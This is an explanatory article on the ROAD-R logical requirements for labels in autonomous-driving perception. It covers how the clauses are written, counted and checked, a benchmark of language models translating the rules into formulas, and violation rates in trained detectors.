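# Logical requirements for road-scene perception in autonomous driving: how they are written, checked and enforced, and what they miss

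## Road-scene labels, thresholds and logical clauses

Logical requirements for road-scene perception are rules, written in formal logic, about which descriptions of a road user can be true at the same time. A self-driving car films the street, and its perception software turns the film into short descriptions, such as "a pedestrian, pushing something, on the left pavement". The software is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, and even after hundreds of thousands of them it may describe a traffic light as both red and green. A requirement states, in a form a computer can check, that no light is both. Engineers can use the rule to test a network, train it or correct its output.

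Much of the work on the subject uses one collection of videos from Oxford. *ROAD* (Singh, Akrigg and colleagues, 2021) labelled what every active road user was doing in the videos, and *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 requirements for those labels.

### From a video frame to a set of labels

3D-RetinaNet, the baseline detector that Singh and colleagues built, processes each video frame together with its neighbours, eight at a time during training. At many preset positions in the image, it proposes a box, defined by four coordinates, and a set of scores between 0 and 1. One score, "agentness", estimates whether the box contains an active road user. The others estimate whether each label applies. The software then discards boxes that score below 0.025 and, where several boxes overlap on the same object, keeps the one with the highest agentness.

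Each label has its own score because several labels can be correct for the same box, as when a car indicates left while turning left. Singh and colleagues therefore chose a training loss that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The scores need not add up to 1, and the loss does not link the score for a red light to the score for a green one.

To turn scores into labels, someone has to pick a threshold θ. Giunchiglia and colleagues count a label as predicted if its score is greater than θ, and otherwise count its negation as predicted. The prediction for a box therefore has 41 entries, one for each label, and each entry is either the label or its negation, such as "Pedestrian" or "not Pedestrian". Suppose the box around our pedestrian has the following scores, with the other 36 labels all below 0.2.

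| Label | Score | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.84 | yes | yes | yes |
| Crossing | 0.62 | yes | yes | no |
| AV lane | 0.57 | yes | yes | no |
| Push object | 0.41 | yes | no | no |
| Cyclist | 0.36 | yes | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.3, the pedestrian is also labelled a cyclist, which the requirements forbid. At 0.7, the pedestrian has no location or action label, which they also forbid. At 0.5, the labels are consistent, but the pushchair is no longer labelled. How well a detector meets the requirements therefore depends partly on where its user sets the threshold. Moving it either way risks violations, because a low threshold admits conflicting labels and a high one drops labels that should be there.

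The last step joins boxes across time into tubes, one per road user. Every box in the first frame starts a tube. In each later frame, the algorithm goes through the tubes in order of average agentness and gives each one the best new box that overlaps enough with its latest box. Any leftover box starts a new tube, and a tube ends after a set number of frames without a match. Each tube then takes the labels with the highest average scores over its length. Singh and colleagues' annotators drew 7,029 tubes by hand, averaging about 80 boxes each, or close to seven seconds of video. But the ROAD-R requirements apply to one box in one frame, so a detector can label a traffic light red, then green, then red again in three successive frames without violating any of them.

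### The Oxford videos and their 41 labels

The footage comes from the Oxford RobotCar Dataset, which the Oxford Robotics Institute released in 2017 after driving a Nissan LEAF with cameras and other sensors around the city's narrow streets. Singh and colleagues picked 22 videos from the front camera. Nineteen last 8 minutes 20 seconds and three are shorter, for a total of 170 minutes. Eight were filmed in sunshine, eight under overcast skies, four at night and two in snow. The annotators drew about 560,000 boxes across 122,000 frames and attached 1.7 million labels to them.

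The human annotations have no boxes for parked vehicles or distant objects, which were judged not to affect what the car should do next. That judgement is debatable for parked cars, because their doors can open. Since these objects have no boxes, a requirement about a box's labels cannot help with them.

ROAD-R uses the following labels. "AV" stands for autonomous vehicle, meaning the car with the camera.

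| Type | Labels |
|---|---|
| Agents (10) | Pedestrian, Car, Cyclist, Motorbike, Medium vehicle, Large vehicle, Bus, Emergency vehicle, AV traffic light, Other traffic light |
| Actions (19) | Move away, Move towards, Move, Stop, Brake, Overtake, Turn left, Turn right, Indicating left, Indicating right, Hazard lights on, Push object, Wait to cross, Crossing, Cross from left, Cross from right, Green traffic light, Amber traffic light, Red traffic light |
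| Locations (12) | AV lane, Outgoing lane, Outgoing cycle lane, Incoming lane, Incoming cycle lane, Pavement, Left pavement, Right pavement, Junction, Crossing location, Bus stop, Parking |

Several of these names are misleading without their definitions. Brake means that the agent is slowing down and its brake lights are lit, so a cyclist squeezing the brake levers does not qualify. Stop means stationary but ready to move. Move on its own means travelling at right angles to the traffic. Driving along the road is labelled Move away if the distance to the camera car is growing and Move towards if it is shrinking. Push object covers pushing a trolley, pushchair, wheelchair or bicycle, and the annotators used it as a single label for walking and pushing together. Wait to cross means standing still on a pavement and facing the road.

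Location labels are relative to the camera car. The AV lane is whichever lane that car is in, so the same stretch of road can be the AV lane in one video and the Incoming lane in another. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), a thesis that uses the dataset, stresses in a footnote that a location label does not refer to the bounding box's coordinates. The label also doesn't give distance, so a pedestrian in the AV lane may be five or fifty metres ahead. Traffic lights have no location label because they don't move.

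ROAD-R's vocabulary also omits four of the 23 actions that Singh and colleagues originally listed: Reversing, Moving left, Moving right (both for changing lanes) and an unlit traffic light. Their counts include 469 boxes of reversing vehicles, but none of the 41 labels describes reversing. A later dataset, *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), has the same three types of label but more of each, with 12 agents, 30 actions and 16 locations.

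### Writing a requirement as a clause

Each label, applied to a given box, is a statement that is either true or false. Propositional logic combines such statements with a few connectives. "Not A" (¬A) is true when A is false. "A and B" (A ∧ B) is true when both A and B are true. "A or B" (A ∨ B) is true when at least one of them is true. The implication "if A then B" (A → B) is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. It is therefore equivalent to ¬A ∨ B.

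Now take the requirement "if it is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". In symbols it is

Crossing → (Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist),

and replacing the arrow gives

¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist.

This is a clause, which is a list of items joined by "or", each of them a label or the negation of a label. Giunchiglia and colleagues write it more compactly as the set {Ped, Cyc, not Xing}. A program checks whether a prediction satisfies at least one item. A box with Crossing and Pedestrian passes, and so does a box around a parked bus with neither label, because "not Crossing" is enough. A box fails only if it has Crossing but neither Pedestrian nor Cyclist.

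Whether a requirement makes sense depends on how its labels are defined. This one sounds wrong in ordinary English because cars cross junctions all the time, but the dataset uses other labels for those cases. Singh and colleagues count 6,046 boxes in which a car is labelled Cross from left, a label the clause above does not mention.

A ban on a pair of labels can also be written as a clause. "Not both red and green", ¬(Red ∧ Green), is equivalent to ¬Red ∨ ¬Green. A clause fails for only one combination of the labels it mentions, so a clause with two labels rules out a quarter of all conceivable label sets, one with three rules out an eighth, and longer clauses rule out fewer. With 41 labels there are 2⁴¹ conceivable sets, about 2.2 trillion.

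A formula is in conjunctive normal form when it consists of clauses joined by "and". Every propositional formula has an equivalent in this form. Giunchiglia and colleagues give the example of a possible requirement, (¬A ∧ B) ∨ C, which becomes two clauses, (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C). They chose the form because many standard solvers, which are programs for logical problems, take input in this form. A prediction is admissible if it satisfies every clause, so the form also makes it easy to identify which clause an inadmissible prediction violates.

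### Measuring accuracy: IoU and f-mAP

Detectors are judged on accuracy as well as on whether they satisfy the requirements. Accuracy depends first on how well the predicted boxes match the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction counts as a match at the usual cut-off of 0.5 but not at the stricter 0.75, which Giunchiglia and colleagues also report. The IoU cut-off is separate from θ, the threshold for label scores.

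The standard score for boxes and labels together is frame mean average precision, or f-mAP. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Spatio-temporal Action Detection* (2023) defines it through the area under the precision-recall curve for detections in individual frames. Precision is the share of detections that are right; recall is the share of real objects that the detector has found. To draw the curve for one label, one ranks the detections by score and goes down the list, as *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) sets out. Say a frame contains two cyclists and the detector reports three:

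- score 0.9, a good box on one cyclist: precision 1, recall ½
- score 0.7, a second box on the same cyclist: precision ½, recall ½
- score 0.6, a good box on the other cyclist: precision ⅔, recall 1

The duplicate counts as an error under the usual convention, which *Human Action Localization with Sparse Spatial Supervision* (2016) states explicitly. Precision is 1 for the first half of the recall range and ⅔ for the second half, so the average precision for Cyclist is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83. If the average precision for Bus were 0.43, the mean over the two labels would be 0.63.

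That mean gives every label equal weight, however rare it is. In one set of Singh and colleagues' results on the test videos, average precision was 71.7% for cars and 0.3% for motorbikes, and the mean over all ten agents was 39.2%. The mean includes a zero for emergency vehicles, although the four test videos contain none. Small differences in f-mAP therefore need some care to interpret.

More importantly, f-mAP has little to do with consistency. It depends on how scores rank within each label, not on a threshold or on how the labels of one box fit together. Suppose a detector with perfect boxes gave every correct label a score of 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.6. Its f-mAP would be perfect, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would attach all 41 labels to every box, so each pedestrian would also be labelled as a bus and a red light.

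### Three meanings of "rule compliance"

"The system complies with the rules" can mean at least three things, including that it follows the highway code. Logical requirements on labels address only one of these meanings, that the labels of a box can be true together. A box labelled both Car and Cyclist breaks such a requirement, and the fault lies entirely with the detector, since no such object was on the road.

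People sometimes cross the road in the wrong place, and a detector has to report it when they do. Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore left out the requirement that "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which ought to hold in theory but may fail on a real street. Singh and colleagues count 1,386 boxes of pedestrians crossing from the left in the camera car's own lane. With the requirement included, the software would treat correct labels for any of these people away from a marked crossing as errors and change them, even though these are the people it most needs to detect.

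Regulators and courts mostly care about the conduct of the automated car itself. British legislation counts a vehicle as travelling "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, and treats travelling "safely" as a further standard. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu et al., 2026) points out that legal duties vary with the situation and the jurisdiction. For example, whether a left turn is lawful may depend on the combination of signals, road markings and right of way. No single bounding box contains that information, and formal versions of traffic law need a richer language than clauses over 41 labels.

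A car can correctly label a school bus as a stationary bus in the incoming lane, satisfy every requirement on those labels, and still drive past it unlawfully. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query raises doubts about whether a 2025 software recall worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026).

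## Writing requirements for agents, actions and locations

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the 243 ROAD-R requirements by hand. Of these clauses, 215 have only two items, and the seven longest have 15 each. All but two either ban a pair of labels or connect an action with the agents that can perform it.

### The requirements by form

| What the requirement does | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
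| Bans two agents together | 45 | ¬Car ∨ ¬Cyclist |
| Bans an agent with an action | 82 | ¬Bus ∨ ¬Push object |
| Bans two actions together | 61 | ¬Indicating left ∨ ¬Indicating right |
| Bans two locations together | 26 | ¬Left pavement ∨ ¬Right pavement |
| Limits an action to certain agents | 19 | ¬Wait to cross ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist |
| Requires a road user to have an action | 8 | ¬Car ∨ Move away ∨ Stop ∨ … |
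| Requires an agent | 1 | Pedestrian ∨ Car ∨ … |
| Requires a location, except for traffic lights | 1 | AV traffic light ∨ Other traffic light ∨ AV lane ∨ … |

Each of the 214 bans consists of two negated labels. Even obvious bans, such as the one on a traffic light that overtakes, have to be written down because the detector scores each label separately and nothing else in the software prevents such combinations. The bans are strictest for agents. The list bans all 45 pairs of the ten agents, so a police car is an Emergency vehicle and never also a Car. Locations are less restricted because they can overlap, as when a car is in the AV lane and at a junction. Only Parking excludes all eleven other locations.

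Another 27 clauses have exactly one negated label. Nineteen of these, one for each action, limit the action to certain agents. The shortest is

¬Push object ∨ Pedestrian,

which means that whatever pushes an object is a pedestrian. The clause for hazard lights lists the six kinds of motor vehicle, and the clauses for red, amber and green signals list the two kinds of traffic light.

The remaining eight start from the agent and require each kind of road user to be doing something. For a pedestrian, the clause is

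The requirement ¬Pedestrian ∨ Push object ∨ Move away ∨ Move towards ∨ Move ∨ Stop ∨ Turn left ∨ Turn right ∨ Wait to cross ∨ Cross from left ∨ Cross from right ∨ Crossing means that anything labelled as a pedestrian must also have at least one of the eleven listed action labels.

Giunchiglia and colleagues explain this clause in English as "A pedestrian can only push objects, move away, etc.", which is misleading. The clause requires at least one action from the list but does not forbid other actions. A box labelled Pedestrian, Crossing and Overtake satisfies it, so ruling out that box requires a separate ban on Pedestrian with Overtake.

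Two clauses contain no negation. One lists all ten agents, so every box must have at least one, and with the 45 bans, exactly one. The other comes from "if it is not a traffic light, it has a location". Rewriting this implication with "or" negates the condition, which cancels the "not" and gives a clause of 14 items, the two traffic light labels and the 12 locations. A traffic light therefore satisfies the clause without having a location.

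No clause links a particular agent or action to a particular location, so the requirements allow a bus on the left pavement. That may be wise, since drivers do sometimes mount the pavement, but it means a detector can mistake the road for the pavement without violating any requirement. The clauses also don't require a traffic light to have a colour. Red, Amber and Green appear only in negated form, so the requirements allow a light that is switched off.

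### From first draft to final list

Giunchiglia and colleagues first wrote an initial set of requirements. They then removed any requirement that the others entail, meaning that any prediction that satisfies the others also satisfies it. Finally, they kept only the requirements that every annotated box in the dataset satisfies.

A single annotation error among about 560,000 boxes is enough for the final step to remove a true requirement. It removed the requirement that no agent can move away from the camera car and towards it at once, because some boxes had both labels by mistake. Giunchiglia and colleagues chose this over correcting the annotations because it kept the requirements consistent with the data and the dataset compatible with its earlier version. A detector can now report that a cyclist is both approaching and receding without violating any requirement. Restoring the requirement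 would cut the number of admissible predictions by about 22%.

The rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, by contrast, is missing because people break it. Including such a rule would require a richer logic, such as one with modal operators, which can express what ought to be true as well as what is.

Comparing the requirements with the annotations cannot tell these two cases apart, because some box fails the requirement in both. It also cannot detect a false requirement that no annotation contradicts. For example, the ban on Red with Amber survived, although British traffic lights show the two together just before green.

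If the requirements had come first, software could have rejected impossible combinations during annotation. Giunchiglia and colleagues similarly expect requirements to prevent some annotation errors, and they consider the effort of writing 243 clauses negligible next to that of annotating 22 videos.

### Clauses that overlap

The clause that limits braking is

¬Brake ∨ Cyclist ∨ Car ∨ Motorbike ∨ Medium vehicle ∨ Large vehicle ∨ Bus ∨ Emergency vehicle.

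One requirement is that any agent labelled Brake must be a cyclist or one of six kinds of motor vehicle. Another, ¬Brake ∨ ¬Cyclist, bans the label Brake for cyclists because it requires lit brake lights. Any box labelled Brake must therefore have at least one of the six motor vehicle labels, so deleting Cyclist from the first requirement leaves the same predictions admissible. Logicians call this step resolution. It combines two clauses, one containing a label and the other its negation, into a new clause without that label.

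Other clauses contain similar leftovers. The pedestrian clause above includes Turn left and Turn right, but the clauses that limit turning do not mention pedestrians. The clauses that require motor vehicles to have an action include Crossing, which the list bans for all motor vehicles.

The second step was meant to remove redundant clauses, but some remain. For example, ¬Car ∨ ¬Red bans a car that signals red. Red requires one of the two traffic light labels, and the list already bans both of those with Car, so this clause adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to 81 of the 82 bans on an agent with an action (the exception is the braking cyclist) and 48 of the 61 bans on two actions, a total of 129 clauses, or more than half of the list.

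Removing the redundant requirements would not change which predictions are allowed, but it would change the number of violations counted. If a detector correctly labels a car as Car and Move away but also adds Red, it violates the ban on Car with Red, the ban on Move away with Red, and the clause that limits Red to traffic lights. This one wrong label produces three violations, but would produce only one under a shorter list with the same meaning. The number of violations per box therefore depends partly on how the requirements are phrased.

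### Counting the admissible predictions

We can measure how much a set of requirements rules out by counting the combinations of labels that satisfy it. Logicians call each such combination a model of the formula, and the procedure model counting. "Model" here does not mean a neural network.

The four labels Pedestrian, Cyclist, Crossing and Push object are enough to show how the requirements work, and they have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The table applies ROAD-R clauses one after another, keeping only these four labels in each clause.

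| Requirement | Combinations it removes | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist | The 4 with no agent | 12 |
| ¬Pedestrian ∨ ¬Cyclist | The 4 with both agents | 8 |
| ¬Push object ∨ Pedestrian | The 2 in which a cyclist pushes something | 6 |
| ¬Pedestrian ∨ Push object ∨ Crossing | A pedestrian with no action | 5 |
| ¬Cyclist ∨ Crossing | A cyclist with no action | 4 |

The remaining combinations are a pedestrian crossing, a pedestrian pushing something, a pedestrian doing both, and a cyclist crossing. Requiring anything that crosses to be a pedestrian or a cyclist would remove no more combinations, because there are no other agents here.

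Giunchiglia and colleagues used a solver called relsat and found 4,985,868 admissible combinations of all 41 labels out of 2⁴¹, or about 2 in a million. A hand calculation comes very close to this figure. The only link between locations and the other labels is that every road user needs at least one location, so one can count the location sets and the action sets separately and multiply the two counts.

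The 26 location bans leave 220 sets of one or more locations. A car can have 13 of the actions. Move excludes Move away, Move towards and Stop, so these four labels have nine possible combinations, which are Move alone or any of the eight subsets of the other three. A car can use either indicator or neither, which gives three options. The other seven actions are unrestricted and give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A car therefore has 9 × 3 × 128 = 3,456 sets of actions, or 3,455 without the empty set. For a pedestrian, the same four movement labels give nine combinations, Wait to cross and the three crossing labels it excludes give another nine, and Push object is unrestricted, so there are 9 × 9 × 2 − 1 = 161 sets without the empty set.

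| Agent | Action sets | Location sets | Admissible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of motor vehicle | 3,455 each | 220 | 4,560,600 |
| Cyclist | 1,763 | 220 | 387,860 |
| Pedestrian | 161 | 220 | 35,420 |
| Two kinds of traffic light | 4 each | 221 | 1,768 |
| Total | | | 4,985,648 |

Traffic lights have one more location set because they need not have a location, and four action sets because they can be red, amber, green or none of these. The total is 220 less than the published count, which would be explained if the solver's input had allowed one kind of road user to have no action.

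The requirements are less demanding than the figure of 2 in a million makes them seem. A typical combination among the 2.2 trillion has about 20 labels, far more than a detector would normally attach to a box. If a detector instead chose exactly one agent, one action and one location at random for each box, 56% of its predictions would be admissible, because the requirements allow 106 of the 190 agent-action pairs and accept any location with them.

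The table also shows that the list is loose for motor vehicles, which account for 91% of the admissible predictions, while pedestrians account for less than 1%. A car can be labelled as stopped, moving away, moving towards the camera, turning left and turning right at the same time, in both the AV lane and the incoming lane, and still satisfy every requirement. Giunchiglia and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. They compare it to the requirements for any other software, which depend on the system's stakeholders.

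### Asking a language model to write the formulas

Writing such a list requires knowledge of both formal logic and road traffic. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could translate rules from plain English into formal logic. Their benchmark, auto-nesy-bench, has 18 tasks, ranging from Sudoku grids to chest X-rays. One of the tasks is ROAD-R, with the original 243 clauses as the correct answer.

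The prompt describes the language model as an expert in constraint modelling and contains a numbered list of the 41 labels and a description of the rules. The model must return a formula in one of five formats. In DIMACS, the standard input format for solvers, each clause is a row of numbers. Pedestrian is number 1 and Push object is number 29, so ¬Push object ∨ Pedestrian becomes "-29 1 0", where the zero marks the end of the clause. Another format uses label names with AND, OR and NOT. For the other three, the model writes a short Python program that builds the formula with an existing library.

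If the answer contains a syntax error, the language model receives the error message and can retry up to five times. The checks cover faults such as a missing zero, an unknown label or a program that crashes, so a well-formed clause with the wrong meaning passes.

Bortolotti and colleagues wrote two descriptions of each task. The detailed one for ROAD-R states most of the requirements, including the 26 pairs of locations. The short one has lines such as "Each agent class can only have its valid actions", so the language model has to work out which actions are valid. It also includes a ban on invalid combinations of agents and locations, but ROAD-R has no such requirements, so a language model would lose marks for adding a reasonable one, such as keeping buses off the pavement.

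Two formulas can look different and still admit the same combinations, so the scoring relies on model counting. Precision is the share of the generated formula's combinations that the correct formula also admits. Recall is the share of the correct formula's combinations that the generated formula also admits. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For tasks with more than 20 labels, including ROAD-R, Bortolotti and colleagues estimate the counts with an approximate counting program.

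In the four-label example, if the generated formula lacks the clause about pushing, it admits the four correct combinations and one incorrect one, a cyclist who is crossing and pushing something. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. If the formula includes that clause but also bans pedestrians from pushing, it admits only two of the four correct combinations, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. The second mistake is more serious if a network has to obey the formula, because the network could never output the labels for a pedestrian pushing a pushchair, however clear the image.

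The researchers tested eleven open-weight language models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. With the detailed descriptions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest F1 averaged over formats and prompting styles, at 0.79. Google's gemma3-27b had the lowest, at 0.04, and more than half of its answers had syntax errors. Across the language models, the average F1 was 0.58 with the Python library CPMpy and 0.36 with DIMACS. With the best format and prompting style for each model, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.98 and the newer gemma4-31b reached 0.99.

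Detailed descriptions also raised the average F1 from 0.33 to 0.46. F1 tended to be lower for longer formulas, by about 0.14 for a tenfold increase in the number of clauses across the 18 tasks. All eleven models were fairly small, so their failures are weak evidence about what the strongest language models can do.

### The generated ROAD-R formula

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with the generated formulas built into the output layer, so that any combination a formula forbids has zero probability. For ROAD-R, they cropped eight-frame clips around the annotated boxes, so the network only had to predict the labels. The network's F1 on the labels was 0.31 with the hand-written requirements and 0.22 with the formula from gpt-oss-120b. Two smaller language models produced nothing usable. The run for olmo3-32b-think crashed, and qwen3-8b gave a degenerate formula, a category that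 includes formulas no combination can satisfy.

The English description already contained mistakes, so errors in translating it into a formula may not explain the fall. It requires anything that pushes an object to be a pedestrian, but also lists "pedestrian and pushing an object" among the pairs that cannot occur together, which bans pushing altogether. It also omits the ban on cyclists who brake, and leaves medium vehicles out of the list of vehicles that must have an action. A literal translation would admit 5,158,128 combinations, 1.03 times as many as ROAD-R's own list. Bortolotti and colleagues report the same ratio for the formula from gpt-oss-120b, so the language model probably translated the description as written.

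This error barely affects scores based on model counting. A ban on pushing excludes every correct description of a person pushing a pushchair or wheelchair, but these descriptions make up only 0.4% of the admissible combinations, because most combinations describe motor vehicles. The literal translation would therefore have a recall of 0.996 and an F1 of 0.98. A score that weighted combinations by how often they occur on the road, or by how much harm a mistake could do, would be more informative.

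Even so, the formula's mistakes may not explain the fall of 0.09. F1 fell by the same amount on a puzzle about coloured shapes, where gpt-oss-120b's formula was equivalent to the correct one. Equivalent formulas can produce output layers with different numbers of parameters, so Bortolotti and colleagues searched for good training settings separately for each formula. For ROAD-R, the search had only 12 short trials, and the final training lasted 10 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the other tasks. The network with the generated formula was trained on batches of 16 clips, and the one with the hand-written requirements on batches of 64. The researchers also report that all the predictions satisfied the correct formula, so the network never labelled a cyclist as braking, although the generated formula allowed it.

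Checking the generated formula against the annotations, as Giunchiglia and colleagues did with their own draft, would have exposed the ban on pushing, since every box labelled Push object violates it. The same check would not have shown that a ban on braking cyclists was missing, because annotations can reveal only requirements that are too strict. To find a missing requirement, someone has to look at what the formula allows and notice something impossible. Bortolotti and colleagues want language models to support experts in this work, not replace them, and point out that people can read and correct the generated formulas.

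## Counting violations in trained detectors

Given a list of requirements, anyone can run a trained detector on video, turn its scores into labels and count the violations. The check needs no human annotations because it only compares the labels within each box. Giunchiglia and colleagues applied this check to six detectors in 2022 and found that more than nine in ten predictions violated at least one requirement.

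### Three measures

Giunchiglia and colleagues report three figures for each detector:

- the percentage of predictions that are not admissible
- the average number of violations per prediction
- the percentage of the 243 requirements that the detector violates at least once

The three measures can differ widely. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes and labels every one as both Left pavement and Right pavement, but violates no other requirement. It scores 100% on the first measure, 1 on the second and 0.4% on the third. Another detector returns 995 admissible boxes and five that each violate 20 different requirements, 100 in total. It scores 0.5%, 0.1 and 41%. The first detector has one systematic fault, which an engineer could probably trace, while the second rarely fails but violates many requirements when it does. The third measure also depends on how much video is tested, because a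 single box can raise it and later boxes can't lower it.

The number of violations at the two extreme thresholds can be calculated without running a detector. If θ is 0 and every score is above it, each box has all 41 labels and violates all 214 bans. The other 29 requirements hold because each contains at least one label without a "not". If θ is 1, no box has any labels, so each box violates exactly two requirements, one requiring an agent and one requiring a location. The other 241 hold because each contains a negated label.

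### The test of six detectors

All six detectors are versions of 3D-RetinaNet built on the image network ResNet50. They differ in how they combine information from successive frames. The last two columns give their f-mAP, in percent, at the two IoU cut-offs.

| Detector | How it combines frames | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | Pools the features of single frames over time | 27.57 | 12.66 |
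| I3D | Extends image filters into the time dimension | 30.12 | 16.29 |
| RCN | Filters space and time separately, with recurrence | 29.64 | 15.82 |
| RCLSTM | Uses memory cells with random connections | 30.49 | 16.64 |
| RCGRU | Uses a simpler memory cell with fewer parameters | 30.78 | 15.98 |
| SlowFast | Runs a slow pathway for content and a fast one for motion | 28.79 | 14.40 |

The detectors were trained without the requirements, but every annotated box they learned from satisfied all 243. Even so, their predictions rarely satisfied them all. Giunchiglia and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The share of non-admissible predictions was lowest at 0.1, at more than 90%, and reached 99% at 0.9. For RCGRU, it was at least 92% at every threshold. Most predictions violated roughly two requirements. The preprint and the later journal version give the same figures.

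Computer Vision News (2022) puts the share at 89%. It reports that Eleonora Giunchiglia, the lead author, had expected 15 to 20% and spent a week checking the results and rerunning the software.

The published images show that some of these violations are contradictions. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the six detectors labelled at least one traffic light as both red and green. Each also labelled one box as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, one as being on both the left and right pavements, and one as both the camera car's own traffic light and another vehicle's. Other images show missing labels, such as a box with no agent label, a box with no location label, and a box labelled as moving away but not as any kind of road user.

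If one agent, one action and one location are chosen at random, the combination is admissible 56% of the time, much more often than the detectors' predictions are. A random combination always has three labels, whereas a detector can attach any number, including none. This suggests that many of the detectors' violations come from how many labels clear the threshold.

### How the threshold changes the count

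Consider a box with four scores: Right pavement 0.80, Pedestrian 0.62, Cyclist 0.55 and Move away 0.35. All other labels score close to zero.

| θ | Labels | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Right pavement, Pedestrian, Cyclist, Move away | 1: two agents |
| 0.5 | Right pavement, Pedestrian, Cyclist | 3: two agents, and neither has an action |
| 0.6 | Right pavement, Pedestrian | 1: the pedestrian has no action |
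| 0.7 | Right pavement | 1: no agent |
| 0.9 | None | 2: no agent and no location |

The number of violations is highest at a threshold of 0.5, which people often choose, as *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) points out. At thresholds in the middle of the range, a box can have both contradictions and omissions.

No threshold makes this prediction admissible, because keeping Move away requires a threshold below 0.35 and dropping Cyclist requires one of at least 0.55. In general, the threshold for a road user must be below the highest agent, action and location scores, but at least as high as the second-highest agent score. No such threshold exists when the second-highest agent score is above the highest action score.

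The detector in this example may still have ranked the labels sensibly. Its highest-scoring agent, action and location are Pedestrian, Move away and Right pavement, which together make an admissible and plausible description. The violations come from applying one cut-off to all 41 labels. Some actions are rarer and harder to recognise than any agent, and may score lower even when they are correct.

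### Boxes with nothing in them

The headline figure also depends on which boxes are counted. Giunchiglia and colleagues evaluate the boxes that the detector returns and describe no further filter. 3D-RetinaNet's usual agentness cut-off is 0.025, a very low threshold. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024) report about 67,000 preset boxes per frame in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, whereas the annotators drew fewer than five. If only one preset box in a thousand were kept, a frame would still have about 67 boxes, most of them around a patch of road, a wall or a parked car that the annotators had skipped.

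A box with nothing in it should have no labels, but the requirements count an unlabelled box as two violations. A detector that returned 100 consistently labelled boxes around real road users and 900 unlabelled boxes around nothing would have 90% non-admissible predictions and an average of 1.8 violations per box. These figures are close to the published ones, even though none of this detector's labels contradict each other.

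Giunchiglia gave Computer Vision News a different explanation, that the share of boxes with violations naturally grows when there are hundreds of requirements to violate. This could also explain the result at low thresholds. If each of the 243 requirements failed independently in 0.94% of boxes, 90% of boxes would violate at least one, and the average would be 2.3 violations per box. The explanation fits less well at a threshold of 0.9. For 99% of boxes to violate at least one requirement through independent failures, the average would have to be about 4.6. The reported average is about two, which is what we would expect if nearly all the boxes were empty. Empty predictions therefore probably explain most of the violations at high thresholds. At low thresholds, the published averages cannot show which explanation is right, because they don't separate contradictions from omissions.

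A fairer test would leave out boxes that the software would never pass on as road users. In *MOD-CL*, Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues (2024) built such a detector from a newer system, YOLOv8. It keeps a box only if at least one agent label scores above the threshold, so it cannot violate the requirement to have an agent. In the example above, it would drop the box at 0.7 and 0.9, leaving only the failures that concern a detected road user. They suspect that this filter contributed to their detector's good results, though they did not test its effect separately. They report precision and recall but no violation rates.

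If a filter drops a box that really contains a pedestrian, it removes the pedestrian along with the violation. A violation count should therefore appear next to recall, because a detector could otherwise lower its count by reporting fewer people.

### Why accuracy didn't help

Giunchiglia and colleagues found no tendency for more accurate detectors to violate fewer requirements. RCGRU was about three percentage points more accurate than C2D at both IoU cut-offs, but it had a higher share of non-admissible predictions and more violations per prediction.

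Part of the reason is that f-mAP does not measure whether the labels on a box are compatible, so a detector can improve its ranking of cyclists without becoming less likely to also label the same box a pedestrian.

The two measures also treat poor boxes differently. A false detection that ranks below all the true ones does not lower f-mAP, so thousands of low-ranked boxes around nothing can have no effect on it. In the violation count, each of them counts as much as the box around a cyclist directly ahead. Suppose training lowers all the scores for a box around empty pavement from just above 0.1 to 0.02. The detector has improved, and its f-mAP may rise. But at a threshold of 0.1, the box goes from having a few labels, which might have been admissible, to having none, which is always a violation. Nobody has published a breakdown of RCGRU's and C2D's violations by requirement, so it is unknown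 whether this explains the gap between them.

### Newer detectors and other roads

The 2022 test is still the main source of violation rates for ordinary detectors. A more recent study, *T-norm Selection for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving with Logical Constraints*, reports that training detectors against the requirements reduced violations on ROAD-R and on a version of ROAD-Waymo with requirements. It also describes a trade-off between violations and accuracy. The *ROAD-Waymo* paper gives accuracy figures for newer baselines, including YOLOv8, but no violation counts. There appears to be no comparable count for vision-language models, which describe images in words. Such a model can name one agent instead of scoring ten, so it might avoid many of the contradictions above, but that is a guess.

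There is also little evidence on how violation rates change when a detector is used on unfamiliar roads. *ROAD-Waymo* took an I3D detector trained on videos from Oxford and tested it on videos from American cities. The detector's f-mAP for agents fell from 24.1% to 5.3%, but the test did not cover violations.

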